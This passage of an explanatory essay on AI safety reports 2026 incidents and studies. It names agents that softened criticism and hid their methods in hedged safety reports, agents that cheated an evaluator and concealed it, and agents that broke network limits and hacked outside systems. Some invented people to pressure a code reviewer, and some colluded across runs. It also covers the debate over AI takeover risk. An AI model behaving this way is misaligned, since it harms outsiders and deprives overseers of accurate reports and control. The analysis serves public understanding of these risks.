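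R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that both of the agents' papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, could read the literature, set up computers and run hundreds of experiments without help. But they gave up their most ambitious ideas within the first day, often because of poor data, and didn't change course when the remaining ideas led nowhere. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra failed in similar ways.

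The agents' response to criticism matters most for safety research. The agents could get reviews from several AI tools, which identified many of the problems that human experts later raised, but they mostly added caveats to their existing findings and carried on. When the tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. One human reviewer complained that the hedged prose often hid what the agent had done. An overall safety assessment written this way would be hard to trust and check.

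Two papers are a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues note that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The reviewers were also unusually well prepared because they already had their own answers. When an agent assesses a new system, nobody will have an answer to compare with the agent's.

The rejections suggest that agents aren't yet ready to take over safety research. That is reassuring only if companies wait until they are, and companies have a strong reason not to. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones). METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed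 about 80% of the increase to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic removed most of the evidence for that 80% from the public version, so outsiders largely have to trust METR's estimate.

The estimate covers tasks that are easy to measure. If agents speed up that work but remain poor at open-ended judgement, new systems will arrive sooner and safety researchers will have less time to examine each one. Christiano expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). They would then have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems.

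### The incidents of July 2026

Nobody has seen either route lead to catastrophe. In the two closest real incidents, both from the summer of 2026, agents went far beyond the limits of a security test.

In the larger incident, agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around network restrictions over several weeks, exchanged messages between runs that should have been separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly. The activity began in May, and the main attack started on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on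 how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The other incident occurred while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether seven models could break into a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the person reviewing its changes. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

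AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off some safeguards to find out what they could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't finish the task within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had never told them not to use the internet in this way, because it hadn't realised it needed to.

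An evaluator who checked only whether an agent had solved the challenge would have missed all of this. AISI found out because its general security monitoring detected data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. By then the activity had gone on for up to three days. Once staff looked into the alert, they shut everything down within an hour.

So the incidents support one part of the case for worry, that a normal-looking result can hide serious misconduct. They also show that people can catch such misconduct in other ways. They provide much less evidence about failures that nobody detects, since we know about these incidents only because someone detected them. AISI is now reviewing its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. Anthropic did the same after the Hugging Face breach and then disclosed that its models had got out of test environments three times,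 according to Anadolu. This suggests that incidents can go unrecognised until someone reviews past tests.

The agents' behaviour was also conspicuous because they attacked outsiders, who had every reason to notice, and produced unusual network traffic. An agent that writes an overconfident safety assessment does neither, so it is harder to detect.

In its August report, AISI could not yet say when the agents understood they were acting in the real world, or to what extent they believed they were in a fictional test. If they believed they were in a test, their conduct was closer to a mistake than to a knowing attack on real people.

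In both incidents, agents also helped one another. After OpenAI deleted the channel its agents had used to share information, the agents found another, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Such cooperation could undermine any safeguard that relies on agents to check each other.

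### The argument over "rogue AI"

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treats the Hugging Face breach as a warning about loss of control, which it defines as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, says three conditions could lead to this: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three came together in this case, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, also says that better planning can make the problem worse when a system pursues the wrong goal.

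The panel accepts that the immediate lesson is about neglected security practices, and it gives no probability for a severe loss of control.

In lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano said that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By this he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the risk at about even if companies developed AI as fast as they could, but hoped that the actual risk was much lower because they wouldn't. He thinks the Hugging Face breach unfolded much as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or try to seize complete power.

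In September, Christiano estimated a 4% chance of catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Since then, he has become more confident that AI progress will keep accelerating. He stresses that any such estimate is a personal judgement. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself.

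Paul Christiano is concerned partly because people may not notice the danger in time. According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he doubts that companies' methods of assessing risk, or AI governance more broadly, are mature enough to detect problems and respond. This is close to the failure that Bowkis and colleagues describe, though Christiano's warning also covers AI systems that deliberately fight for control.

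Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, sees the incidents as a new case of the old problem of systems finding shortcuts their designers didn't intend. People built these agents to find security holes and put them in flawed or permissive environments. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incidents, and that the more immediate danger is people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm.

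John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, accepts that the agents pursued their objectives in ways nobody intended, but he told Anadolu that this is far from the science-fiction story in which AI rapidly grows too intelligent for people to control. He points out that AI companies benefit from dramatic accounts of what their systems can do. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, replied that publicity can't explain why similar behaviour has appeared in so many tests, including the UK government's.

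Mitchell's explanation accounts for much of the evidence. AISI accepts that the way it designed and configured the test partly enabled the agents' behaviour. The explanation accounts less convincingly for the deception, because AISI asked Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network, not to deceive strangers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, adds that companies stand to gain billions of dollars by preventing such behaviour but still haven't managed to.

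Even if Mitchell is right about the incidents, a company could still release a dangerous system because of flawed research by AI agents. The research agents that Bowkis and colleagues describe write what their reviewers find convincing because training has rewarded it, not because they have gone rogue.
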